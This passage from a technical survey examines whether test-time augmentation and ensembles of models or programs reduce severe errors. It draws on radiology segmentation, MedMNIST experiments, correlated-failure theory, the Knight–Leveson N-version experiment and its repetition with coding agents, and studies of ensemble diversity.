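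Greedy search produces the same list of transformations for every input, but a crop that suits an image of a rose may ruin one of a bougainvillea. In *Learning Loss for Test-Time Augmentation*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2020) therefore trained an additional module to predict, from the input, the classifier's loss under each transformation. The classifier runs only on the views with the lowest predicted losses, and the program averages the results. Kim and colleagues report better robustness to corrupted images. *Dynamic Test-Time Augmentation via Differentiable Functions* (2022) objects that the module chooses among only 12 transformations and that the gain in robustness is small. *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances* (2022) describes a method that learns a range of suitable transformations for each image and samples from it at random. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*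 (2026) examines whether a uniform choice is good enough for systems that recommend a user's next item.

Choosing views for each input has a weakness as protection against severe errors. The module learns from examples to predict loss, so its predictions are least reliable on inputs unlike those examples, and the classifier is also more likely to fail on such inputs.

### False structures in X-ray images

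Most of this research measures accuracy. Butoi and colleagues also counted gross errors in which their model sometimes marks structures that cannot be in the image, such as toes in a chest X-ray. They call the average number of such structures per image the anatomical false-positive rate. A structure counts as marked if the model gives even one pixel a probability above 0.5.

The tests used eight collections of real X-rays, none of which the model had trained on. Butoi and colleagues chose the number of views beforehand, using separate images. The first view was the original X-ray, and the other 15 were random combinations of flips, inverted brightness, and small changes in contrast, sharpness and noise. Training had included all of these transformations. The second kind of ensemble was five networks with the same design, each trained on a different mixture of images. The Dice score in the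 table measures how much the predicted outlines overlap with the correct ones, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

| | False structures per image | Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| One network, one view | 3.64 | 0.866 |
| One network, 16 views | 2.35 | 0.870 |
| Five networks, one view | 1.43 | 0.874 |
| Five networks, 16 views | 1.18 | 0.875 |

Sixteen views removed about 35% of the false structures, and five networks removed about 61%. The five networks needed only five runs per image instead of sixteen, but five times as much training. Adding views to the five networks removed 17% of the remaining false structures and raised the time per image from 74 milliseconds to 1.24 seconds. That delay is trivial for a radiologist reading one X-ray but might matter during an operation guided by live images.

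The Dice score hardly changed because it covers only structures that are present in the image. A model that outlines both lungs perfectly but also labels toes that aren't there still gets a perfect score. Anyone who compared the four systems by Dice score alone would conclude that ensembles were not worth the trouble.

The false-structure count is unusually sensitive to variance. Each image has 65,536 pixels, and a single one with too high a probability is enough to add a false structure. If a pixel reaches 0.6 in one view and stays near 0.1 in the others, averaging removes the false structure. The count therefore favours any method that smooths out isolated peaks.

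These false structures are doubtful examples of severe failures. Butoi and colleagues did not rate them for harm, and a doctor who sees toes marked on a chest X-ray will ignore them. A program that processes the outlines automatically might not, but it can filter out many of them. The team's program for measuring spinal curvature, for example, removes stray dots by discarding any vertebra that covers less than 0.1% of the image, or about 65 pixels. Plausible errors, such as a vertebra marked in the wrong place on a spinal X-ray, would be more dangerous, but the count excludes them because it covers only structures that could not appear in that type of image.

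The evidence shows that averaging can remove many gross errors that a standard score does not detect, but the evidence is weaker for the cases where harm seems most likely. Butoi and colleagues report that the model still fails on severe injuries and other very unusual X-rays, which they attribute to gaps in the training data. These errors are part of the model's bias, and more views of the same X-ray would not supply what the training data lacked.

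### When extra views lower accuracy

*I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (Medeiros, April 2026) found that test-time augmentation can seriously reduce accuracy. Medeiros trained four kinds of model on each of three collections of small medical images from the MedMNIST benchmark: PathMNIST (tissue from bowel cancer patients), DermaMNIST (skin lesions) and BloodMNIST (blood cells). He compared each model's accuracy on the original images with its accuracy when its predictions were averaged over 50 altered views of each image, which combined flips, small rotations and crops with changes in colour and blur. The table gives the change in percentage points.

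| | PathMNIST | DermaMNIST | BloodMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −5.3 | −0.5 | −7.7 |
| Simple neural network | −0.6 | −0.1 | −8.8 |
| Small convolutional network | −28.6 | −2.4 | −14.8 |
| ResNet-18 | −31.6 | +1.6 | −10.0 |

Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 cases, but the harm was less consistent than that count suggests. Three of the drops were smaller than one percentage point, and the smallest amounts to about two of the 2,005 test images. Other drops were large, such as ResNet-18's fall from 87.0% to 55.4% on the tissue images.

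Flipping or slightly rotating a picture of a blood cell does not turn it into another type of cell, so the first assumption probably held for most of the views. The second assumption did not hold. Medeiros describes the training images as unaugmented, so the models were first given altered images in the test. He mostly blames batch normalization, a standard component of convolutional networks that rescales signals inside the network using averages stored during training. Altered images produce signals that these averages do not fit. Batch normalization cannot be the whole explanation, because logistic regression does not use it and still lost 7.7 points on the blood cells.

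Replacing the original image with a single altered view lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on the tissue images by up to 43 points, and averaging over more views recovered only part of the loss. This supports the diagnosis of bias, because averaging would have largely cancelled random errors. The paper is inconsistent on this point, since its abstract says the damage gets worse with more views.

The study has other weaknesses. The images measure only 28 by 28 pixels, so even a small rotation changes a large share of each one, and Medeiros expects less harm at higher resolutions. He trained every model from scratch, whereas developers often start from a network trained on millions of pictures. The paper is a short preprint by a single author, its main table has no margins of error, and the experiments took about an hour in total. Its code is in a repository named AI-Scientist-v3, which suggests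 that an automated research system may have done some of the work. The results illustrate what can go wrong when a model has never seen the transformations, but other researchers would need to repeat them before anyone relied on the exact figures.

FleXray avoided this problem by training on all the transformations it later used for its views. It also included the original image among the views. Medeiros left the original out of his main experiments but tested adding it separately. With one altered view, adding the original reduced the small convolutional network's loss on the tissue images from 37.0 points to 8.6, and ResNet-18's loss on the blood cells from 21.1 points to 2.6. The benefit shrank with ten or more altered views, because the original was then only one vote among many. Medeiros also tried updating the stored averages to fit the altered images, a form of test-time adaptation.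 This improved results on the blood cells but worsened them on the tissue images.

Giving the original image a fixed weight keeps its influence from shrinking as altered copies are added. Bai and colleagues give it half the total weight however many views they add, and *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning* gives it 0.4, against 0.6 for eight altered copies together. Suppose a model gives a melanoma a probability of 0.9 of being melanoma on the original photograph. If all nine images count equally, the answer changes to benign when the average over the altered copies falls below 0.45. With a weight of 0.4 on the original, that average has to fall below about 0.23. The fixed weight also makes mistakes on the original harder to correct. If the model gives melanoma a probability of only 0.1 on the original, the altered copies must average more than about 0.77 to correct the answer,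 compared with 0.55 under equal weights.

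## Independent and shared errors

Showing a model more views of a picture cannot make up for what it never learned. Separately trained models differ more in their predictions than one model does across views, so a developer might expect a vote among them to catch the worst mistakes as well. The developer would be assuming that each model is usually right, that the models err independently, and that both are true on the inputs where an error would be severe.

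### The jury argument

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, worked out the basic argument for juries. Suppose three members each choose between two answers, and each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. By Lyons and Vanderkulk's reliability formula, rewritten for failures, the vote's error rate is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

The first term is the probability that all three members are wrong, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. At p = 0.01 the formula gives about 0.0003. Five members would reduce the error to about 0.00001, and as long as p is below one half, enough members can bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

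For small p, three votes divide the error rate by roughly 1/(3p), so the improvement is larger for rarer errors. The error rate falls by a factor of about 34 if each member errs once in 100 inputs, and by a factor of more than 3,000 if each errs once in 10,000. This calculation assumes that every input carries the same small risk, so it can overstate the protection against rare severe errors. A member can also err once in 10,000 inputs by failing every time on one unusual kind of lesion. If all three members have that weakness, voting does not reduce those errors.

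The formula also slightly overestimates the risk of error, because when there are more than two possible answers, two wrong members may disagree with each other. That leaves no majority, and the system can then pass the case to a person.

### Members that err together

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a one-factor model for members whose errors are partly shared. Credit analysts use the same model for borrowers who default together. On each case, member i has a hidden score

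Zᵢ = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × εᵢ.

W is a random number shared by all members, and εᵢ is a random number specific to member i. Both follow the standard normal distribution. A high W means the case misleads all members. A member is right if its hidden score is at or below Φ⁻¹(a), where a is its accuracy and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ. The latent error correlation ρ is the correlation between the members' hidden scores, not between their errors.

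Now fix W and add members without limit. Their individual deviations average out, and the share of members that are right settles at

Φ( (Φ⁻¹(a) − √ρ × W) / √(1 − ρ) ).

This share is above one half only if √ρ × W is below Φ⁻¹(a). The majority is therefore wrong whenever W exceeds Φ⁻¹(a)/√ρ, and the probability of that is

Φ( −Φ⁻¹(a) / √ρ ).

At 99% accuracy, Φ⁻¹(a) is about 2.33. With a latent correlation of 0.6, dividing by √0.6 gives about 3.00, and a standard normal variable exceeds 3.00 with a probability of about 0.0013. An ensemble with an unlimited number of these members therefore has an error rate of about 0.0013, more than four times that of three independent members. Three members with this correlation would have an error rate of about 0.0042, or 14 times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

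The table shows how this floor depends on the correlation when each member is 99% accurate.

| Latent correlation | Error rate with unlimited members |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.00001 |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| 0.6 | 0.0013 |
| 0.9 | 0.0071 |
| 0.99 | 0.0097 |

The floor, the error rate that remains however many members vote, is about a hundred times higher at a correlation of 0.6 than at 0.3, so a rough estimate of the correlation gives almost no idea of the floor. At a correlation of 0.99, which may be closer to the case where one model votes on many views of the same input, the floor is 97% of a single member's error rate.

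The same dependence also gives a larger value when measured as a latent correlation than as a correlation between errors. In the example with ρ = 0.6, the correlation between errors is only about 0.18. That is still large for members that are right 99% of the time. When one errs, a second also errs about 19% of the time, compared with 1% under independence.

Li and Hai prove that if ρ is above zero for both good and bad cases, no rule that uses only the votes can remove the floor, even with unlimited members. Such a rule can use at most the share of members that voted yes, and any share can occur in both good and bad cases. Li and Hai also let ρ differ between the two kinds of case. In tumour detection, scans with a tumour would have one correlation and healthy scans another. A single correlation for all scans would mostly reflect the healthy ones, so it would give little information about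 missed tumours.

### The worst case for a vote

The one-factor model assumes a particular pattern of shared errors, but under any pattern, a majority vote's error rate is at most twice its members' average error rate. To see this, let X be the share of members that are wrong on an input. The vote can be wrong only if X is at least 1/2. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level is at most its average divided by that level. The average of X is the members' average error rate, so the probability that X reaches 1/2 is at most twice that rate. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning* (2026) presents this as the first-order bound for majority votes.

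A majority vote can do worse than its members. Suppose three models classify 1,000 photographs. Models A and B are both wrong on five, A and C on another five, and B and C on a further five, and there are no other errors. Each model makes 10 errors, but the vote makes 15, because two wrong models outvote the right one in each case. If each model's error rate is p, the vote's is 1.5p. This is the maximum for three members, because each wrong vote requires at least two individual errors and the individual error rates add up to only 3p. With five members the maximum is 1.67p, and it approaches 2p as the number of members grows.

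If the three models instead give the same wrong answers on the same 10 photographs, all 10 are synchronized failures and the vote makes 10 errors. If no two models err on the same photograph, the vote makes none. An ensemble of three models with 99% accuracy can therefore make anywhere from 0 to 15 errors per thousand photographs. Real errors seldom divide up neatly enough to produce 15, but a developer who knows only the members' accuracy can't rule that out.

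### Inputs that mislead most members

Even if the members are usually right and their errors overlap little overall, the vote may fail on dangerous inputs, where an error does serious harm. Suppose that 1% of inputs are dangerous, and that each member errs with probability 0.7 on these and 0.05 on all others. Suppose also that the members err independently on any given input. The formula for three members, 3p² − 2p³, then applies to each group of inputs separately, and similar formulas cover larger ensembles.

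| Members | Errors on ordinary inputs | Errors on dangerous inputs | Errors on all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 70% | 5.65% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 78.4% | 1.50% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 83.7% | 0.95% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 87.4% | 0.89% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% | 1.00% |

Taking the majority of three votes cuts the total error rate by almost three quarters but increases errors on dangerous inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, errors on ordinary ones fall from 495 to 72, while errors on dangerous ones rise from 70 to 78. If only errors on dangerous inputs count as severe, the severe-error rate rises from 0.70% to 0.78%. Majority voting reduces errors on inputs that the members usually get right and increases them on inputs that the members usually get wrong. The 15 worst radiology questions in the test by Wind and colleagues were ones the models usually got wrong, with more than half of the models giving a harmful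 answer to each. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call a similar outcome among language-model agents a "confabulation consensus" in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*.

The usual statistics would not reveal the problem. The members in the example are about 94% accurate, and their error correlation over all inputs is only about 0.08. Fitting the one-factor model to these two figures would give a latent correlation of about 0.24 and a floor of about 0.07%, but the actual limit is about 15 times as high, at 1%. The normal distribution in the one-factor model spreads difficulty smoothly over all inputs, whereas in the example it is concentrated in a small group. A floor calculated from average accuracy and average correlation can therefore be far too low when rare inputs cause many of the shared errors.

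### Why separate development does not make failures independent

The table is a small instance of a general model developed for software in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985). The model covers all the programs that separate programmers might write to one specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on x, which measures how difficult the input is.

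Draw two programs at random. Each fails on x with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, the probability that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average program's failure rate. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together at a rate of E[θ]². The actual rate exceeds this by the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if all inputs that occur in practice are equally difficult. In the example with dangerous inputs, the square is 0.0032 and the variance is 0.0042, so two members err together more than twice as often as they would if their errors were independent.

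Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins under changing conditions. In one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, in the other with probability 0.6, and both conditions are equally common. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together with probability (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26, instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent. Neither coin influences the other, but they agree slightly more often than independent coins would because they share the same conditions.

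This distinguishes programs that are developed independently from programs that fail independently. Even if teams work without any contact, as N-version programming requires, their programs will still fail together on difficult inputs. Similarly, training networks from different random starting values at best makes their errors independent on a given photograph, but it doesn't make all photographs equally difficult. The one-factor model is the special case in which difficulty follows one particular distribution.

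Eckhardt and Lee had no data on the difficulty of inputs, so they calculated with invented distributions. In one of them, about 99% of the inputs cause no program to fail, no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail, and the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five versions lowers the failure rate about a hundredfold, but would lower it more than a hundred-thousandfold if the versions failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

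In this distribution, voting still helps a great deal. They proved that it helps on average whenever no input makes more than half of the programs fail. If some inputs do, they set a limit on the failure rate that no number of versions can lower, and adding versions can eventually make the system worse, as it does in the table above after the seventh member. In their most extreme example, 60% of programs fail on one group of inputs and none fail on the rest. The average failure rate is tiny, yet a single program fails less often than any ensemble. Hardware modules only need to work more than half the time overall, but for software and trained models this has to be true on each kind of input.

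An input that is difficult for one kind of program may be easy for another. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended an earlier model of coincident failures to versions developed by different methods, and showed that this diversity lowers the probability of several versions failing at once.

### The experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson had already tested whether real programs behave this way by the time Eckhardt and Lee published their report. They had students write 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to check 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle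 of a given radius.

The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. They received 15 worked examples, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson generated a different set of 200 for every program, because a common set would have filtered out the same faults from all the programs. They then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested several million times. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results, and a run counted as a failure if any of them was wrong.

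Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently at their individual rates. Knight and Leveson calculated that the two figures are 100.51 standard deviations apart, well above the threshold of 2.33 they had set for rejecting independence.

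| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs, so a shared education does not explain the overlap. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine both failed on 325 inputs.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the specification required. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot one of the two ways this can happen. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that contained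 it, but those programs failed together because of it on only eight inputs. Programs with the same mistake therefore do not always fail on the same inputs, which is why the experiment counted failures and not faults.

Voting would have prevented most of the failures in this experiment, although people often cite it as evidence that voting doesn't work. No input caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail, so a vote among all 27 would have been right every time. In the average set of three programs, calculated from the table over all 2,925 possible sets, two or more members fail on about 37 inputs in a million. The average single program fails on 702, about 19 times as many. If the programs had failed independently, the average set would have failed on about one input in a million, so voting helped a lot but much less than the theory predicted. Knight and Leveson wrote that an N-version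 system may be less reliable than independence suggests. They didn't claim that the method never works, but they advised against relying on it where lives are at stake until there was more evidence.

The experiment is limited as evidence about severe failures. In real use, the program would output only one of its 241 results, the launch decision. The other 240 are intermediate steps, so the failure count mixes wrong launch decisions with intermediate errors that might have made no difference. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their studies, although the most experienced of them shared several faults with others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating its claims.

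A million tests were enough to compare these programs' failures because the programs failed often enough. The independence assumption would matter most for life-critical systems, but Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify it at the extremely low failure rates those systems need.

### The repetition with coding agents

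In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents instead of students. A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it write, run and correct code. The researchers combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations and had each write one program from the original specification. Of the 69 configurations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. Most of the others failed for basic reasons, such as producing no program or one that crashed immediately.

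On a million random inputs, two or more of the 48 programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115.36 times expected if their failures were independent. Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible sets of three programs, counting a set as failing when at least two of its members failed. Single programs averaged 387.44 failures, and sets of three averaged 130.99. The researchers call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

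The averages depend heavily on one program. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, while one failed 10,469 times, which was 56% of all the failures. Without it, the average single program would have about 173 failures and the average set of three about 123, so voting would reduce failures by less than a third instead of two thirds.

Nearly all the remaining failures come from one group of programs. The published counts fit a pattern in which 18 programs, including the worst one, all fail on the same 419 inputs, two others share ten failing inputs, and one more fails alone. Any set of three with at least two of the 18 fails on all 419 inputs. There are 5,406 such sets, and another 46 contain both of the programs that share ten failing inputs. The total is 5,452, which matches the number of sets that ever failed. The next table splits the average number of failures the same way.

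| | Single program | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| On the 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
| On all other inputs | 230 | 0.03 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed nearly all the failures unique to one program but only about a sixth of those that 18 programs shared, as the difficulty model predicts. On the 419 inputs, 18 of 48 programs fail, so θ is 0.375, and the probability that a majority of three fails is 3θ² − 2θ³, or about 0.32. Three votes therefore help little on inputs where more than a third of the members fail. A larger vote would do better because θ is below one half, and all 48 programs voting together would have been right on every input.

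The main shared mistake involved two of the 15 conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them, especially when the points are almost in a line. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several agent systems. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems right for a smaller group of failures about angles, where the text allows two readings, but the programs that used the wrong circle solved a different problem from the one specified.

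Because 27 of the programs never failed, the best-member baseline is zero failures in a million tests, which no ensemble can beat. Voting is a better choice only for someone who can't tell the good programs from the bad ones. A randomly chosen program had a 56% chance of never failing, and a random set of three had a 68% chance but took three times as much computation to run.

In this experiment, more testing would have distinguished the programs that make the shared mistake from those that don't. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests but only a 1.5% chance of passing 10,000. A developer who put the effort into a longer test and then ran one program that passed would almost certainly have avoided the shared mistake, while a set of three programs drawn at random had a 31% chance of containing at least two that make it.

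The longer test requires a reference program that supplies the right answers. Ron and colleagues wrote one in Python and checked it with 82 unit tests. Voting needs no such program, which is an advantage when nobody can supply the right answers in advance. Some engineers have proposed testing programs by comparing them with each other and treating agreement as a sign that both are right. Knight and Leveson warned that this depends on the same assumption of independence. Two programs that both use the wrong circle would probably agree on all 419 inputs and pass.

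## Building members that fail differently

The 18 programs that shared the circle mistake came from several agent systems and were written in three programming languages. They still failed on the same 419 inputs because none of those differences affected the cause of the mistake. Developers of perception systems can also make ensemble members differ in several ways, but each way keeps members from sharing an error only if it changes the cause of that error.

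| What differs | Errors it can separate | Errors the members still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Borderline guesses that depend on chance during training | Wrong labels, missing kinds of case, limits of the architecture |
| Training data | Gaps and wrong labels in one collection | Gaps and wrong labels common to all collections |
| Architecture | Patterns that one design learns badly | Wrong labels, missing kinds of case |
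| Training objective | Mistakes that one objective penalises too little | Wrong labels, missing kinds of case |
| Sensor or camera | Dirt, obstruction, a broken sensor | Gaps in the model, if all sensors feed the same one |
| Input transformation | Mistakes caused by framing or brightness | Whatever the model never learned or the camera never saw |

The members of a standard deep ensemble differ only in their random seeds. They share the same architecture and training data, and the seed sets their initial weights and the order in which they see the examples. The ensemble averages their predicted probabilities.

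It is especially hard to stop ensemble members from sharing errors caused by wrong labels. Suppose annotators followed a mistaken guideline and labelled one pale kind of melanoma as a mole throughout a collection. Two networks trained on it will both call such melanomas moles, even if their architectures differ, and the better they fit the data, the more reliably they will do so. Training on random resamples does not help, because every resample contains the same wrong labels. A network trained on another hospital's images might get these cases right, unless that hospital's annotators followed the same guideline.

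### Disagreement and double faults

Two simple measures describe how far a pair of members fail together. Disagreement is the share of cases on which exactly one of them is right, and the double-fault rate is the share on which both are wrong. If the members have error rates p₁ and p₂ and a double-fault rate F, then

disagreement = p₁ + p₂ − 2F.

Disagreement rises when members make more errors, as well as when they share fewer of them. Two models that each err on 2% of cases and share half of those errors disagree on 2% of cases. Two worse models that each err on 10% and share a fifth of those errors disagree on 16%. The worse pair disagrees eight times as often, but its models are also wrong together twice as often, on 2% of cases rather than 1%.

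More disagreement between models can be harmful even when their accuracy stays the same. The next table again uses three models that each make 10 errors on 1,000 photographs.

| Pattern of errors | Average disagreement of a pair | Average double-fault rate | Errors of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three err on the same 10 | 0% | 1% | 10 |
| Each pair shares 5 errors | 1% | 0.5% | 15 |
| No shared errors | 2% | 0% | 0 |

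The middle row has more disagreement than the top row and half the double-fault rate, but the vote makes five more errors. A photograph that all three models get wrong counts as three double faults, one for each pair, while a photograph that only two get wrong counts as one. The vote makes one error in either case. The double-fault rate is a better guide for a two-member system that hands over control when its members disagree, because only a double fault can then go unnoticed.

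Researchers have proposed dozens of such measures. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, recount that a well-known comparison of many of them found none that predicted an ensemble's performance better than the rest. They started from the loss instead and proved that, for several common losses,

expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity.

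Bias here is the error that remains in a typical model, variance is the spread between training runs, and diversity is the members' disagreement, measured without reference to the right answer. Raising diversity usually changes bias and variance too, so Wood and colleagues argue against maximising it. Their formula covers squared error and cross-entropy but not a plain count of errors. For counts, they found that the effect of disagreement depends on the right answer. In a majority vote of three, a single dissenting member is outvoted whether it is right or wrong, so the same amount of disagreement can accompany a correct or an incorrect result. A severe-error rate is a count, so measuring disagreement without the right answers gives little information about it.

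### Training networks to disagree

A random forest is an ensemble of decision trees, each trained on only part of the data. This weakens each tree, but the ensemble gains more from the added variety than it loses. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether the same is true of neural networks. They trained 574 ensembles, most with four members, and added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised disagreement between members.

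Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks, but it made 61% of the 134 ensembles of large networks worse and did not significantly change another 29%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.5% accuracy with ordinary training, 71.1% with a moderate reward for disagreement and 70.2% with a strong one.

Abe and colleagues attribute this to the large networks' high accuracy. Most of their predictions are confident and right, so a member can differ on those only by becoming less confident or wrong. A reward could limit disagreement to the remaining errors only if those errors were known in advance. An ordinary ensemble had correctly classified most of the images on which disagreement grew.

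Developers can also vary an ensemble's members without weakening them by combining different architectures that perform equally well. Abe and colleagues assembled more than 1,400 such ensembles from existing networks. When the members performed equally well, mixed ensembles did slightly better than four networks of the same architecture. Choosing stronger members helped far more, even though the strongest networks made nearly identical predictions.

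This is good advice for lowering the average loss, which the study measured, but it is less useful against rare severe errors. Members that make nearly identical predictions also repeat most of each other's remaining mistakes, and a low average loss does not show how many of those mistakes are dangerous.

### Different models or different cameras

Fumio Machida and colleagues at the University of Tsukuba have applied N-version programming to trained models and call the approach N-version machine learning. The versions can be different models, one model with different inputs, or both. The traffic-sign system of Gao and colleagues has three versions with different architectures: AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. Qiang Wen and Machida had earlier analysed three-version systems that vary both the models and the inputs.

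An object detector draws a box around every object it finds and names it. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how much using different cameras and using different detectors each contribute to reliability. They drove a simulated car with five front cameras, spread over 1.2 metres, and took 2,000 pictures with each. One system ran the same detector, YOLOv8n, on up to five cameras. The other ran up to five different detectors on the centre camera.

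For each picture, the real objects and every false detection by any member form one list. "Shared errors" in the table is the share of this list on which all members were wrong, averaged over the pictures. The table also gives mean average precision (mAP), a standard score for detectors from 0 to 1, for a rule that keeps a box if at least half of the members report it.

| Members | Shared errors, adding cameras | Shared errors, adding models | mAP, adding cameras | mAP, adding models |
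|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| 3 | 13.3% | 6.8% | 0.402 | 0.560 |
| 5 | 9.7% | 4.4% | 0.374 | 0.559 |

Three different models on one camera shared about half as many errors as one model on three cameras. Adding cameras also lowered the score of the combined output, but the comparison was somewhat unfair to the added cameras because the reference answers covered only the centre camera's view. A nearby object appears in a different part of the image when the camera is 60 centimetres to the side, so a correct detection there may have counted as an error.

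The gain from adding models is smaller when measured against the best individual member. The table starts from YOLOv8n, which was not the best detector; RetinaNet alone scored 0.588. Four models with the same voting rule scored 0.609, but with five the score dropped below RetinaNet's. Nagao and Machida also tested all 35 three-model combinations from a pool of seven detectors, and none matched RetinaNet under this rule.

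Detectors with similar designs shared more errors. Three versions of YOLO were all wrong on 13.1% of the list, while FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, were both wrong on 7.1%. But SSD was the weakest of the five original detectors, and accepting every box that either FCOS or SSD reported gave a score of 0.551, lower than the 0.570 FCOS scored alone.

The shared-error measure also has a flaw that makes noisy members look useful. Suppose a picture contains 10 objects and two detectors both miss the same 2, so shared errors make up 20% of the list. If one detector also reports 10 objects that do not exist, the list grows to 20 entries and the shared errors fall to 10%, even though both detectors still miss the same 2 objects. Where missed objects could be pedestrians, developers should count shared misses separately from shared false alarms.

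### Members trained on faulty data

Combining different architectures can protect an ensemble against some faults in the training data its members share. In *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data* (2021), Chan, Narayanan and colleagues damaged three image datasets by mislabelling, repeating or removing random examples. They then trained seven different architectures on the same damaged data and combined their predictions by majority vote. The table shows percentage accuracy on undamaged test images.

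| Training data | Traffic signs, ensemble | Traffic signs, best member | CIFAR-10, ensemble | CIFAR-10, best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 92.4 | 94.7 | 90.3 | 92.8 |
| 30% repeated | 92.0 | 93.2 | 86.9 | 84.6 |
| 30% removed | 88.3 | 86.4 | 82.0 | 79.4 |
| 30% mislabelled | 91.6 | 89.0 | 79.9 | 72.7 |

With clean data, the best member beat the ensemble. With 30% of the labels wrong, the ensemble beat the best member by 2.6 percentage points on the traffic signs and by 7.2 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles. The most accurate architecture with clean data was not always the most accurate with faulty data, so a developer who suspects faults may not know which single network to choose.

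These results are consistent with the example of the mislabelled melanomas, because Chan and colleagues chose the wrong labels at random. If 30% of the signs for a 70 km/h limit are mislabelled evenly across the other 42 classes, each wrong class receives about 0.7% of the signs and the right one keeps 70%, so the networks have no consistent mistake to learn. If annotators had given most of these signs the same wrong label, all seven networks would probably have learned it, and the ensemble would have voted for it.

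Random faults also lead members to different wrong answers. With half of the labels wrong, four of the seven networks misread one picture of a 70 km/h sign, and each chose a different wrong class. The right answer got three votes, one short of a majority, so the system could detect the disagreement and alert the driver.

Chan and colleagues also claim that the ensemble is at least as resilient as its most resilient member, except when 80% of the labels are wrong. Their measure, the share of previously correct answers that become wrong after training on the damaged data, favours the ensemble. For a single network, they counted every image it had got right after clean training, but for the ensemble they counted only the images that all seven networks had got right, which are easier.

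In one experiment, researchers measured how much more the ensemble members' answers varied when the vote was wrong than when it was right. The larger this difference, the more easily disagreement reveals an error. It grew more when the ensemble went from three members to five than from five to seven. But the researchers added the most resilient networks first, so the later members were weaker, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of number from the effect of quality.

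### Small groups and rare classes

An ensemble may improve average accuracy but do little for the cases that cause most of the harm. When Chan and colleagues mislabelled 30% of the traffic signs, the ensemble lost the most accuracy on four classes, which by the dataset's numbering are the 20 km/h limit, two bend warnings and the pedestrian warning. When they removed examples from CIFAR-10, accuracy fell most for cats, and the same combinations of networks tended to misclassify them. They suggest adding specialist members trained on more examples of the weak classes, but did not test this.

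*FAIR-Ensemble* (2023) is more optimistic, reporting that ensembles of a single architecture improve results for minority groups. It recommends adding members even after average performance stops improving. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024), Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues point out that most of those experiments compared the classes that networks handled best and worst. They instead compared groups of people by age, gender and race, using ensembles of ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, on two collections of faces and one of chest X-rays.

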